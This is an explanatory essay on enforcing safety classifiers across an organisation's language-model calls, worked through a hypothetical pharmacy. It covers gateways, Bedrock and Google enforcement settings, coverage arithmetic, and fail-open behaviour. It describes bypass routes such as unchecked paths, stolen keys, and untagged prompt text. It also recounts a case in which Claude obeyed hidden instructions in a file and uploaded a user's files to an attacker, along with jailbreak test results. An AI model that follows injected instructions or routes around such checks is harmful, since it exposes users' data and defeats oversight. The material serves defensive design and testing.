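The policy version specifies the categories, the thresholds and the classifier. If the security team lowers a threshold on Tuesday, it can't claim that Monday's calls met the new threshold. The team also can't state the version exactly if the classifier's supplier upgrades the model without telling its customers.

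What counts as an effect depends on the program. The check has to finish before a customer reads the web chat's answer, before a pharmacist reads the nightly summary, and before the ordering agent sends an order to a supplier. If the gateway checks an answer piece by piece and stops it halfway, the guarantee has failed for the part already on the customer's screen.

The guarantee is only that every call is checked, not that the verdict is right. AWS advertises in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) that its guardrails help block up to 88% of harmful content. That figure is the vendor's best case, so at least 12% would get through even if every call were checked.

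The guarantee doesn't require anything to be blocked, either. agentgateway's *Bedrock Guardrails* describes the gateway's audit mode, which, like Model Armor's inspect-only mode, records the verdict and forwards the content unchanged. The pharmacy therefore needs to add to the guarantee that the enforcement point stops any text whose score reaches the threshold.

If the team discovers that the batch job calls the provider directly, they can block those calls or narrow the stated scope to the other three programs. The narrower statement would be true, and management could plan around it, but the batch job would still call the provider directly.

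### What a gap in coverage costs

Coverage is the share of model calls that pass through the check. Suppose coverage is 90% and the pharmacy has bought a better classifier, which catches 95% of the violations in the calls it checks. If violations are spread evenly over all calls, the pharmacy catches 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of all violations.

More generally, if v is the share of violations that travel on checked paths and m is the miss rate, then

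share of violations caught = v(1 − m)

The share v equals coverage only when violations are spread evenly. For 1,000 violating messages, the numbers work out like this:

| Where the violating messages go | Never checked | Checked but missed | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on checked paths | 0 | 50 | 950 |
| Spread evenly, with 90% coverage | 100 | 45 | 855 |
| 30% on the unchecked path, which carries 10% of calls | 300 | 35 | 665 |
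| All on the unchecked path | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the attacker knows about the unchecked path and uses it. Coverage is still 90%, but the attacker's messages never reach the classifier, so its accuracy makes no difference.

People may need no skill to find the unchecked path. If the mobile app lacks the check, a customer whom the web chat refuses might ask the same question in the app. Suppose a fifth of violations come from people who reach the unchecked path this way, and the rest are spread evenly. The pharmacy would then catch 68.4% of violations.

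These figures also help decide what to fix first. With violations spread evenly and coverage at 90%, improving the classifier from 95% to 99% would catch 36 more of the 1,000 messages, while extending coverage to 100% would catch 95 more. Even a classifier that caught only 88% would catch slightly more with full coverage (880 messages) than the 95% classifier does with 90% coverage (855).

The gap is hard to notice from the gateway's own data. In the evenly spread case, the gateway receives 900 violating messages and blocks 855, so its measured miss rate is the expected 5%. When all the violations take the unchecked path, the gateway's logs contain none, and the security team might conclude that customers have stopped sending them.

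### Four designs when application code fails

Application code can break the guarantee in two ways. A developer may leave out the check by mistake, or an attacker may take over the program, run code inside it and read everything it can read. How much of the guarantee survives each failure depends on the design. One of the designs below uses egress control, a rule enforced outside the program that limits which network destinations the program can reach.

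| Design | A developer skips the check | An attacker controls the program |
|---|---|---|
| Library call inside each program | The model answers the unchecked call | The attacker can remove the check and falsify the program's logs |
| Gateway, with the provider's key also in the program | A call straight to the provider succeeds | The attacker can use the key to go around the gateway |
| Gateway that alone holds the key, plus egress control | A call straight to the provider fails | The attacker can reach the provider only through the gateway |
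| Check inside the provider's service | The provider still checks the call | The provider still checks calls under the pharmacy's account, but not the attacker's calls elsewhere |

With a library, the pharmacy can guarantee to management only that every call in the reviewed version of the web chat goes through the library. If an attacker controls the web chat, the pharmacy can't guarantee anything about its calls.

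A gateway improves on this less than it seems to if the programs keep their own copies of the provider's key, because they can still bypass it. The mobile app's team might still have the copy it used before the gateway existed, or might keep one as a fallback for outages. The gateway could check every call for months only because nobody called the provider directly. But the pharmacy can guarantee only that the gateway checks the calls that reach it, which is of little use to management.

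Taking the key away from the programs stops them from using the pharmacy's account directly. It doesn't stop an attacker who brings their own key or sends the text to a different provider. Egress control blocks both by letting the web chat connect only to the gateway and the few other systems it needs. With both measures in place, a compromised web chat can still call the model, but the gateway checks and logs each call.

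The guarantee covers only model calls, so an attacker who compromises the web chat could still make it show customers text that no model wrote.

Egress control is harder to apply to the ordering agent, which has to reach suppliers' websites. If one of those sites offers a chatbot, the agent can send text to a language model without breaking any network rule. The pharmacy would have to restrict what the agent can send to each site, or state that its guarantee doesn't cover other companies' models.

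A check inside the provider's service applies wherever the pharmacy keeps its keys, because every call under the pharmacy's account reaches that service. However, the check covers only that account. An attacker who controls the web chat could call the same provider with their own account, and a rule based only on the destination address couldn't distinguish between the two accounts.

Amazon partly addresses this by letting customers connect their networks to Amazon Bedrock through a private endpoint, which has its own list of permitted callers and actions. AWS's *Implementing least privilege access for Amazon Bedrock* warns that an organisation's central access rules don't apply to a caller whose identity belongs to an outside account. Only the endpoint's list applies to that caller, and only if the network forces traffic through the endpoint.

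Providers can also leave gaps. In *Azure AI Foundry (Classic) Content Filters not working*, Klymok (2025) reported that a custom filter attached to a model in the older version of Microsoft's Foundry blocked nothing when he used the model through an agent, even though he tried to trigger every category. A Microsoft moderator replied that the filter worked when a user tested the model directly, but that the agent path might not be applying it. This is one user's report with a tentative diagnosis, although the moderator mentioned similar reports from others. The moderator's suggested workarounds included calling Azure AI Content Safety separately, which would make the application responsible for the check again.

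### Failures in the framework and the gateway

Requests can skip a security check even when the developer has written it correctly and left it in place. This happened to users of Next.js, a web application framework that lets developers put security checks in middleware. Next.js marked some of its own internal requests to prevent infinite loops. *CVE-2025-29927* (Next.js, 2025) explains that a researcher's report showed a request could exploit this mechanism to skip the middleware.

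The flaw affected self-hosted applications that checked a user's permissions only in middleware. NIST's *CVE-2025-29927 Detail* lists its severity as 9.1 out of 10, which counts as critical. The Next.js team received the report on 27 February 2025, began examining it on 14 March and wrote the first fixes the same day. The team released fixed versions of the two newest release lines by 18 March and of two older ones by 23 March.

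The published accounts concern permissions, not content safety, but a classifier call in middleware could have been bypassed in the same way. If the pharmacy had built its web chat this way, a message could have reached the model without a score, and the application team would have found nothing wrong in its own code. A gateway between the web chat and the model would still have checked the message, because the flaw affected only what happened inside the application. Next.js recommended that organisations that couldn't install the update block outside requests with the internal marking before they reached the application, which is also a control outside application code.

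The gateway can also fail, with wider consequences. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets programs call many providers' models in a single way. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public index from which Python developers install packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. In both, malicious code in the gateway's main server program searched for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, then sent them to a website whose name resembled LiteLLM's. FutureSearch, which first reported the release to PyPI, adds in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the malicious code spread to Kubernetes clusters, groups of machines that run an organisation's software.

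The attackers probably got in through a security tool. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that LiteLLM's build system ran a vulnerability scanner called Trivy without pinning its version. They believe a compromised version ran in the same environment that held LiteLLM's long-lived publishing credentials, and that the attackers used those credentials to upload the packages. This is the company's own account, and an outside security firm was still investigating when they wrote it.

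The design in which the gateway alone holds the key makes a theft like this more damaging. An attacker with the pharmacy's key could call the provider from their own computer, where the pharmacy's egress control has no effect. Three precautions would have limited the damage:

- **Fixed versions.** Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected, because that image installs specified versions of its components. The pharmacy could likewise install only a gateway version that it has already tested.
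- **Egress control on the gateway.** The gateway needs to reach the model providers and not much else. If the pharmacy had allowed only those destinations, the malicious code couldn't have sent the secrets directly to the attackers' website.
- **Limits on where a key works.** AWS recommends rules under which a customer's resources accept requests only from expected networks. A stolen credential would then be useless from an attacker's computer.

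A check inside the provider's service would also still apply to calls under the pharmacy's account, wherever they came from.

The gateway had a second problem a few weeks later. NIST's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail* describes a flaw in the code that checks whether a caller has a valid key for the gateway. Someone without a key could read the gateway's database, and possibly change it, which could expose the provider credentials stored there. ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026) cites the security company Sysdig, which saw attempts to exploit the flaw within about 36 hours of its disclosure. On 8 May 2026 the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, added the flaw to its catalogue of those that attackers are known to have used, and gave agencies three days to act.

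The flaw affected versions from 1.81.16 up to, but not including, 1.83.7, so it was present in 1.83.0, the clean version LiteLLM released after the March attack. LiteLLM had checked its releases for malicious code, but this flaw was an ordinary programming mistake. Both incidents were about stolen credentials, and the accounts don't describe anyone switching off content checks. But someone who can run code in the gateway or change its settings may well be able to switch them off. The people who run a gateway therefore have to secure it at least as carefully as the applications it protects.

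### Two kinds of enforcement in Amazon Bedrock

A guarantee that a guardrail covers "every call" can depend on many settings, as Amazon's documentation shows. AWS offers two ways to enforce a guardrail in Bedrock. Under the access condition introduced in March 2025, the application names a guardrail in its request, and Bedrock rejects the request if the name doesn't satisfy the customer's rule. Under organisation-wide enforcement, generally available since April 2026, Bedrock applies the guardrail itself, even if the application doesn't name one.

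The strength of the access condition depends on how an administrator writes the rule. AWS publishes a sample for whole organisations that rejects calls that name no guardrail but accepts calls that name any guardrail. AWS kept the sample broad so that customers could apply it across many accounts and add stricter rules in particular ones. Without those stricter rules, an application team could satisfy the rule by creating an empty guardrail and naming it. Turbot (2026), which sells tools for managing cloud accounts, adds a second statement with a list of approved guardrails, so that the team's empty guardrail no longer satisfies the rule.

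The rule also has to list every kind of call that matters. The sample lists two Bedrock actions, and AWS explains that denying those also denies the newer Converse interface. But starting a batch job is a separate action, which the sample omits, although other rules in the same guide include it. If the pharmacy's nightly job used Bedrock's batch feature, the security team would have to test whether the rule stopped it.

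Organisation-wide enforcement takes this work away from the application teams. An administrator creates a guardrail in the organisation's management account and saves a numbered version that the other accounts can't modify. The administrator then gives those accounts permission to use the guardrail and attaches a policy to the whole organisation, a group of accounts or a single account. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* says that Bedrock then applies the guardrail to every model call from those accounts. The fixed version is the "stated policy version" that the pharmacy's guarantee needs.

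An application can add its own guardrail, and Bedrock applies it alongside the central one. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), a draft guide from the feature's preview, explains that the more restrictive control applies when the two overlap. The ordering agent's team could therefore tighten the central policy but not loosen it.

The most important gap in the guarantee comes from input tags, which an application can put around part of a prompt to mark what the guardrail should inspect. Tagging saves processing when a prompt combines a customer's question with long product information that someone has already vetted. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policy syntax and examples* defines an "honor" setting, which makes the guardrail inspect only the tagged text in a request that has tags, and an "ignore" setting, which makes it inspect everything. Under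 "honor", a careless or compromised application can leave most of a prompt outside the tags, where the guardrail will not inspect it.

The example policy on the same page uses "honor", so an administrator who copied it would leave the choice to the applications. The preview guide's example also uses "honor", although its instructions say to choose "ignore" to prevent a bypass. In the April release, AWS calls the choices "Selective" and "Comprehensive" and describes Comprehensive as the safer default for customers who don't want to rely on callers. According to AWS's *SelectiveContentGuarding*, an administrator can set this separately for user messages and for system prompts (the standing instructions an application gives the model), so the security team has to check both settings.

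Another gap arises because AWS divides its data centres into regions, and a guardrail exists only in the region where someone created it. The organisation's policy also lists guardrails region by region. If the pharmacy sets up enforcement in Frankfurt but forgets Ireland, a developer could switch the web chat to Ireland, perhaps without realising that the guarantee doesn't cover it there. The pharmacy could prevent this with an access rule that denies Bedrock calls in every region it hasn't set up.

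Administrators can also include or exclude particular models. Each exclusion is reasonable to want but leaves a gap in coverage, so the pharmacy should write it into the guarantee. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* mentions a further exclusion for "reasoning content blocks", the intermediate text that some models produce before an answer. If the web chat displayed that text, customers would read output that no guardrail had checked. This enforcement doesn't cover models outside Bedrock, so an AWS customer has to use ApplyGuardrail for those.

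It is less clear what happens if an administrator mistypes the guardrail's identifier. AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies* warns that every Bedrock call in the affected accounts will fail, which would cause an outage but let no unchecked call through. The April announcement, however, lists both unusable models and "non-enforcement of safeguards" as consequences. The pharmacy would be wise to try this in a test account before relying on either description.

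### Tests for finding unchecked paths

An organisation can look for bypasses without attacking its own classifier. It needs a harmless test phrase that the policy definitely blocks, such as a made-up word on a list of banned words, and access to its own network, accounts and records. These tests cover most of the gaps described above:

- **Send the test phrase down every path.** Try each program, each feature that calls the model, each region and each model, including the batch job and anything that runs only after an error. The phrase should produce a block and not just a log entry, because a gateway in audit mode would pass the second test and fail the first. Klymok found the gap in his agent this way. In Bedrock, the response also contains information about the enforced guardrail.
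- **Put the phrase outside the tags.** If an application can exempt part of a prompt, tag a harmless sentence and leave the test phrase untagged. The guardrail should still block the request.
- **Call the provider directly.** From the machine that runs each program, try to reach the provider without the gateway, first with whatever credentials the program holds and then with a key from an unrelated test account. Both attempts should fail. AWS recommends a similar test, which confirms that Bedrock calls work only through the private endpoint.
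- **Turn off the gateway in a test environment.** Any program that still gets answers from a model has another path, or is failing open (letting requests through when the check is unavailable).
- **Compare the records.** Match the provider's usage records with the gateway's logs by account, region and model, since a small gap can disappear in a grand total. This test can't find calls to a provider that the organisation doesn't know about, so someone should also look through the network logs and expense claims for other AI services.
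- **Search the access rules.** Look for permissions to call a model that don't require a guardrail. Datadog's *IAM customer managed policies should enforce Bedrock Guardrails at runtime invocation* describes an automated test of this kind, which also fails rules that grant every Bedrock action at once. It looks for the presence of a guardrail condition, so a person still has to check which guardrails the condition accepts. For organisation-wide enforcement, AWS advises checking the policy that actually applies to a few representative accounts after each change.

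Test results cover only the paths that existed when the tests were run. AWS gives the example of its Converse interface, which it added as a new way to call models that customers could already reach through an older interface. A rule that lists forbidden calls can miss a new interface until someone updates the list. The pharmacy should therefore repeat the tests whenever it adds a program, model or region, and whenever its provider introduces a new way to call a model.

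## What a central check cannot see, and what it costs

Even if the pharmacy closed every bypass, its gateway would check each message with less information than the sending program has. The gateway receives the text and perhaps the name of the calling program, while the web chat also has the customer's login, and its developers know what the product is for. This is the best argument for putting the check inside the application, and computer scientists made a general version of it decades before language models.

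### The end-to-end argument

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) argues that a network can't fully provide some functions, because only the applications at its ends have the information needed to do them correctly. Its main example is a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The copy can go wrong if the first disk returns bad data, a program copies the data incorrectly, the network loses or changes data, or either computer crashes.

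A perfectly reliable network removes only one of these threats. To be sure the copy is correct, the program has to read it back from the second disk, compute its checksum (a short number that almost certainly changes if the data change) and compare it with the original's. Once the program does this, a more reliable network only reduces how often it has to retry.

At M.I.T., a network checked data on every hop between gateways, so application developers assumed their transfers were safe. One gateway had a fault that swapped two bytes about once per million bytes while it copied data in its own memory, where no check applied. The fault corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to correct them by hand from old listings. The pharmacy's developers could make a similar mistake if they dropped their own checks because "the gateway handles safety".

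Saltzer and colleagues call the argument a guideline, and they describe a case where it doesn't settle which layer should encrypt data. An application that needs to keep its data secret should encrypt the data itself. But a designer may also want the network to encrypt everything, in case a misbehaving program deliberately sends out something it shouldn't, since that program can't be relied on to encrypt it.

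At the pharmacy, the application has the best information for judging a message, but the security team can't rely on four applications to make sure the judgment happens. The end-to-end argument is therefore a much stronger objection to a central verdict than to central enforcement.

### Who is asking, and what the product is for

Two reports on Microsoft's support forum show what a filter can get wrong without this information. Both are users' own accounts, and neither thread includes the filter's scores.

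Müller (2025) was developing software that writes clinical notes for psychologists and psychiatrists. He reported in *Azure OpenAI* that the filter blocked routine phrases such as "no self-injury intentions", although every user was a logged-in, licensed clinician. He had already loosened the settings as far as he could and asked for an exemption. A Microsoft moderator replied that the system can't inherently tell a clinical assessment from a real expression of intent, and that the core filtering is "centrally governed". Exceptions were possible for tightly controlled clinical systems, but only with documented safeguards.

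The moderator also suggested starting each note with a label identifying the writer as an authenticated clinician, but warned that this might not work. Anyone can type such a label, so it would be poor evidence. Müller's login system could establish who the user was, but a label inside the prompt doesn't give the filter that proof.

Rota (2026), in *Azure OpenAI content_filter 400 errors blocking safe vaccine misinformation correction*, described an assistant that answers patients' questions from public-health sources. The content filter allowed "Are vaccines safe?" but returned an error for "I heard they cause autism. Is this true?" before the model could answer. Patients who have heard this claim are among those such an assistant most needs to reach.

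A volunteer moderator suggested that the application recognise these questions and reword them in neutral clinical language before sending them. This might well help patients, but the application team would learn how to get text past the central check, and the filter would score the reworded text instead of the patient's own question.

Some errors like these come from a weak classifier rather than missing context. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) tested legal and compliance questions that contain alarming words, such as whether posting radical slogans on foreign platforms is a crime. A model with no training on such material wrongly flagged 85 of 238 acceptable questions. After training on similar ones, it flagged one. The model still had no information about who was asking, so the wording alone was enough to identify nearly all the questions as acceptable.

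But the training also lowered accuracy on a broader safety test from 60.3% to 56.8%, and accuracy recovered only when Chen mixed general examples back in. If the pharmacy tuned its shared classifier to customers' questions about medicines, it would have to check that the classifier hadn't become worse at classifying suppliers' catalogues.

A product's purpose is harder to infer from a message. "Which supplier has the cheapest morphine?" is an ordinary question for the ordering agent but a strange one in the customers' web chat. *Persona Guardrail*, by Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues at Uber (2026), measured how much it helps to know the purpose. The test used four agents, for office work, team messaging, banking and travel. Some of the hardest messages were requests sent to one agent that would have been fine for another.

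| What the classifier received | Out-of-scope messages it blocked | Acceptable messages it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A general description of the agent | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| A list of permitted requests | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| The same list after one revision | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| A list of forbidden requests only | 14.5% | 8.7% |

The researchers labelled the test messages using the same kind of list that they gave the classifier, which favours the versions with a list of permitted requests. Even so, the gap is large, and the forbidden list did badly because nobody can list every request that falls outside a travel agent's job.

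Uber's classifier is itself a shared service, with one model that applies each calling agent's own list. The application team gives the central check its knowledge in the form of a policy. If the check doesn't know what an application is for, that is a reason to give it more information and doesn't by itself require moving the check into the application.

### Where a piece of text came from

Information about the origin of text is easier to lose. When the ordering agent combines a manager's request with a supplier's catalogue page, its code has a record of which part came from outside, but the gateway may receive one long prompt. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the filter for attacks hidden in documents works only if the application marks the documents in a set format. If the developers forget the markers, a central filter cannot reliably restore them.

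The same problem affects controls that don't classify text. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an example, a security flaw in Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent for office work. Cowork ran code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the rest of the user's system, and could reach only approved internet addresses. These included Anthropic's API, which Cowork needs to work.

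An outside party showed Anthropic how an attacker could use this. A malicious file in the user's work folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them through Anthropic's API with the attacker's key. The egress control allowed the upload because the destination was on the approved list, and the files ended up in the attacker's account.

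Every component had worked as designed. Anthropic concluded that it had misunderstood its own list of approved addresses. Approving an address also approves every function that anyone can use there, including uploads to a stranger's account.

Anthropic fixed the flaw with a proxy that intercepts traffic to its API and passes only requests carrying the session token issued to that virtual machine. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because, in Anthropic's words, "only the VM knows provenance". Anthropic's servers couldn't make this check because a Cowork request looks the same to them as any other customer's.

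This is an example of the end-to-end argument, but the repaired check is still enforced outside the model's control. Anthropic didn't ask Claude to verify whose key it was using. A check can therefore be local without being inside the application's own code. The pharmacy could likewise run a small proxy beside the ordering agent to record which text came from suppliers.

Moving a check closer to the program gives it better information but less protection from the code it restrains. Of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms, Anthropic identifies two that would survive an agent gaining full control of the virtual machine, because they operate outside the machine's operating system.

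### Delay

A blocking check adds its own running time to every request, and a separate service adds a trip across the network. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) gives the total for a model with a filter on each side:

total time = prompt filter + model + response filter + 2 × network time

The same paper cites measured delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn, depending on the classifier. At Uber, Pal and colleagues measured a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds per check on a single accelerator chip, with nine out of ten checks finishing within about 61 milliseconds. Those figures exclude network and application time. When the team tried models hosted by outside companies, they could not consistently meet a 100-millisecond limit because of the extra network trip.

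Suppose the pharmacy's checks take 25 milliseconds each, plus 10 for the network. Two checks add 70 milliseconds to a web chat answer, which no customer will notice. The ordering agent might call the model twenty times for one order, so its forty checks would add 1.4 seconds. *Guardrails*, the documentation for the German company Aleph Alpha's AI platform, puts each check with Llama Guard 3 at about half a second to two seconds. At that speed, forty checks would take between 20 and 80 seconds, not counting the network.

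Aleph Alpha's platform runs quick checks first, such as searches for fixed patterns, and stops once one of them blocks the message. This saves time on messages that violate the rules, but most messages are acceptable, and those still have to pass every stage.

Another way to save time is to run the check while the model writes and withhold the answer until the verdict arrives. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) tested this with two graphics processors. The checks added no delay because the model always took longer to write its 200-token answer (a token is a word or part of a word), but they still had to run on the second processor. The ordering agent could also use this method if it waited for the verdict before sending an order.

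Anthropic inspects what tools return to its agents, despite the delay, because checking the logs later may not reveal an attack. If a malicious document has led an agent to send out data, the log shows a successful call that the agent had permission to make.

### Answers that appear before the check finishes

Many chat products display an answer as the model writes it. A classifier that needs the whole answer can't approve it in time, so the operator has to decide how much unchecked text a customer may read.

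If the model writes 50 tokens a second and a check takes one second, 50 more tokens appear before the check finishes. Holding back the entire answer avoids this, but a customer may well leave during the wait. In one test from *ADTGuard* (2026), an answer of 1,024 tokens took 19.3 seconds to generate.

*ADTGuard* monitors the answer at every token instead. This added about 2.3 milliseconds per token and raised the total time for that answer by 12.4%, to 21.7 seconds. Constant monitoring shortens the wait for a verdict, but it can't determine what an unfinished sentence will mean. The first half of a warning about a dangerous dose may look just like the first half of a recommendation.

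Microsoft's model service, like its gateway, cuts off a streamed answer only when the filter detects a violation. If an application has an output check, Aleph Alpha's platform refuses streamed requests unless the application's policy explicitly accepts the risk. If the policy does, the platform sends text as the model writes it, checks each part once that part is complete, and finally checks the whole response. It holds back only the signal that the answer is complete.

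The pharmacy has no reason to accept this risk in its batch job, because no pharmacist watches the summaries appear. It might have a reason to accept it in its web chat. The security team can enforce either choice centrally, but it needs the application teams to tell it which programs benefit from streaming.

### Private text in another service

A message to a pharmacy may mention a pregnancy, an addiction or an HIV prescription. If a separate company runs the classifier, the pharmacy discloses this information to one more organisation. Running the classifier on the pharmacy's own servers avoids this extra disclosure, as does running it inside the model provider's service, since the provider receives the text anyway.

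Even so, how a service is set up can change who receives the text. Aleph Alpha offers a fallback for when its own copy of Llama Guard is unavailable, which sends the content being checked from the customer's cluster to an outside host. It is off by default, and an operator has to enable it in two separate places.

Logging prompts and responses creates a second copy of them. Microsoft says that it doesn't store prompts or completions for content filtering, though it separately monitors use of the service for abuse. According to Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings*, operators must turn on logging to view the results of Model Armor's floor settings checks, and this also records all prompts and responses. A central log that helps a pharmacist investigate a complaint therefore also contains customers' medical questions.

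Stricter privacy makes the classifier's errors harder to measure. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), a paper by Microsoft researchers, considers services where no person may read customers' text. The operator has a record of each block but can't check whether it was right. The researchers used labelled examples from elsewhere to train or prompt a second model to predict when a guardrail had made a mistake. They tested it on 13 public datasets, each time leaving the test dataset out of the labelled examples.

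The weakest of three guardrails made the right decision 58% of the time. The best second model correctly judged whether that guardrail was right 84% of the time. Some services also forbid other models from reading the text, so the researchers tested a simpler predictor that received only a scrambled numerical representation of each message. It was 59% accurate, barely better than assuming the guardrail was always right. Most of the benefit therefore depended on letting another model read the private messages.

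*HE-Guardrail* screens text while it remains encrypted. Running Llama Guard this way took about 140 gibibytes of extra graphics memory, many times what an ordinary classifier needs. The pharmacy would probably spend less running an unencrypted classifier on its own machines.

### When the check is unavailable

If the classifier stops responding, the enforcement point must either fail open and let the next message through unchecked, or fail closed and refuse it.

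Suppose the check is available 99.9% of the time and the four programs make 1,000,000 calls a day. On average, the check is unavailable for 1,000 of them. Using the earlier assumption that one message in a thousand violates the policy, the two choices come out like this:

- If the check fails open, about one violating message a day gets through because of outages. The classifier already misses about 100 a day.
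- If the check fails closed, the pharmacy refuses about 999 acceptable messages a day because of outages. The classifier already blocks 9,990 by mistake.

Failing open seems better on these numbers, but they hold only if violations are spread evenly over time. An availability of 99.9% allows almost nine hours of outage a year, possibly all at once. About 42,000 messages would go through unchecked in each hour of outage. An attacker who noticed this could save their attempts for an outage, or try to cause one.

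Failing closed also makes every program depend on one more service. If the model and the check are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, customers get answers about 99.8% of the time. When the check fails, all four programs stop, including those whose messages carry little risk.

Microsoft states that if its filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering, which may surprise a security team that has promised to check every call. The application receives a normal success code, with an error message inside the part of the response that describes the filter's results. Microsoft advises developers to look for that message, so when the filter fails, the application has to enforce the check instead of the provider.

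Google Cloud documents similar behaviour for Gemini models. The platform skips Model Armor and continues if Model Armor is temporarily unreachable or has an internal error. It also does so in any region where Google offers the models but not Model Armor, which leaves a permanent gap in coverage. In blocking mode, however, the platform still reports configuration errors such as missing permissions or an exhausted quota, and a request fails if its template doesn't exist in the region that handles it.

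Aleph Alpha's platform fails closed by default, and an operator can change this for each application. Under the default, the platform also blocks a message if the judging model returns something other than a clear verdict.

The pharmacy doesn't have to accept its provider's choice, because its gateway could check for Microsoft's error message and withhold the answer, which would keep the decision outside application code. But the right response still depends on the program. The batch job can wait an hour and try again. The ordering agent can pause, since a late order usually does less harm than a wrong one. In the web chat, a bare refusal could endanger a customer asking about an overdose, so the application should at least show an emergency number and a way to reach a pharmacist, and only its developers can supply that message.

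### A central minimum with stricter local checks

Many organisations could settle the argument by having a central team set a minimum for everyone and letting each application add whatever stricter checks its purpose requires. Google's floor settings are designed for this. They screen calls to Gemini models and also limit the templates that application teams create. According to Google Cloud, nobody can create or update a template that is less strict than the floor.

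That limit matters because a request that names its own template uses that template instead of the floor settings. With the limit in force, the ordering agent's team could tighten the filters but not loosen them. Google says a template is compared with the floor settings when someone creates or edits it, so the security team should also review older templates whenever it raises the floor.

However, a project can override the floor it inherits. An administrator can set a floor for an organisation, a folder of projects or a single project, and the most local setting takes precedence where they conflict. A project can also disable the inherited settings altogether. In Google's example, a folder requires a filter for malicious links and a project inside it requires one for prompt injection. Because the project's settings take precedence, its team may lose the link filter by accident unless it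 copies the folder's requirement too. The pharmacy would have a real minimum only if application teams couldn't change their own project's floor. In Bedrock, by contrast, the stricter control applies when a central and a local guardrail overlap.

A firm minimum solves only half of the problem, because local checks can make the result stricter but not looser, which is what Müller's clinicians and Rota's patients needed. Local knowledge cannot restore a message that a central filter has already blocked, and every added check can block acceptable messages that the others would have passed. The minimum therefore has to suit the program with the best reason to handle difficult text.

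For the pharmacy, that is probably the batch job. A pharmacist should find out if a customer has sent a graphic account of self-harm, but a central threshold at medium would keep it out of the summaries. The security team could set the central threshold for self-harm at high and have the web chat apply a stricter one. But then the stricter check would depend on the web chat's code and have all the weaknesses that led the team to choose a gateway.

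Keeping enforcement central and varying the policy by program works better. On Aleph Alpha's platform, the caller's verified access token determines which application's policy applies, and the caller can't choose another. A policy can also label a message instead of blocking it. The message then reaches the model with a notice naming the category, so the model can decline or answer only the harmless part. The pharmacy could label self-harm in the batch job, block it at medium in the web chat, and block the sexual exploitation of children everywhere.

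Somebody still has to stop an application team from writing a policy that allows everything. At Uber, agent teams propose changes to their own lists, while a central list of common attacks applies to every agent. According to Pal and colleagues, each new version first runs on real traffic without affecting anyone, and an independent reviewer must approve it before it takes effect. They report that in production the system blocks fewer than 1% of acceptable messages and allows fewer than 2% of those it should block. These are the company's own figures. The system checks only what users send and the agent's final answer, not the actions in between.

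This leaves the applications to make judgments that depend on facts the gateway never receives, such as whether a customer has a prescription for the medicine they ask about. It also gives the security team more work, because each program needs a reviewed policy. Aleph Alpha's platform usefully rejects any application it doesn't recognise instead of applying the default policy. Under that rule, a fifth team at the pharmacy would have to agree on a policy before its program could go live.

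## How classifiers hold up against people who try to get past them

The pharmacy's classifier misses 10% of violating messages in ordinary traffic, where most people write a message once without thinking about the filter. An adaptive attacker changes each attempt based on how the defence responded to the last. If the web chat refuses a question about abusing a medicine, the attacker rewords it and asks again, learning from each refusal which wordings to avoid. The pharmacy can't use the 10% miss rate to estimate how long the attacker would take to get past the classifier.

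### What a test set measures

A measured miss rate is an average over the violating messages in a test set, but an attacker needs only one wording that still asks for the forbidden advice and scores below the threshold. They can keep trying different wordings until they find it.

Attackers may get past a classifier even if it made no mistakes in testing. Suppose it catches all 1,000 violating messages in the pharmacy's test. The pharmacy can then be about 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 0.3%, using the statistical rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of items tested. If an attacker can generate a million rewordings, a miss rate of 0.3% would let 3,000 of them through. The miss rate for those rewordings could be much higher, because the rule applies only to messages like those the pharmacy collected.

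A test made up of known jailbreaks is closer to a real attack, but the testers still choose the prompts in advance. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which announced a new defence from Anthropic, reports a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time once the new classifiers guarded it. Anthropic then invited the public to spend a week attacking a system that used the same technique. Nobody got it to answer all eight forbidden questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most or all of the questions in a domain. Nobody could have predicted from the 4.4% success rate when the system would fail.

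### The arithmetic of repeated tries

If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance of success per try | After 10 tries | After 100 tries | After 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
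| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If each attempt has a small chance of getting past a classifier, cutting that chance to a tenth means an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same overall chance of success. This helps, but perhaps not much if a program writes the attempts and nobody limits their number.

Real attackers don't make independent tries, so it helps to compare the formula with a measurement. Anthropic reports that on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, about 0.1% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded, and around 5–6% of attacks succeeded after 100 adaptive attempts. These figures measure the model's own resistance, not a separate classifier's, so the pharmacy can't use them as a miss rate for its gateway.

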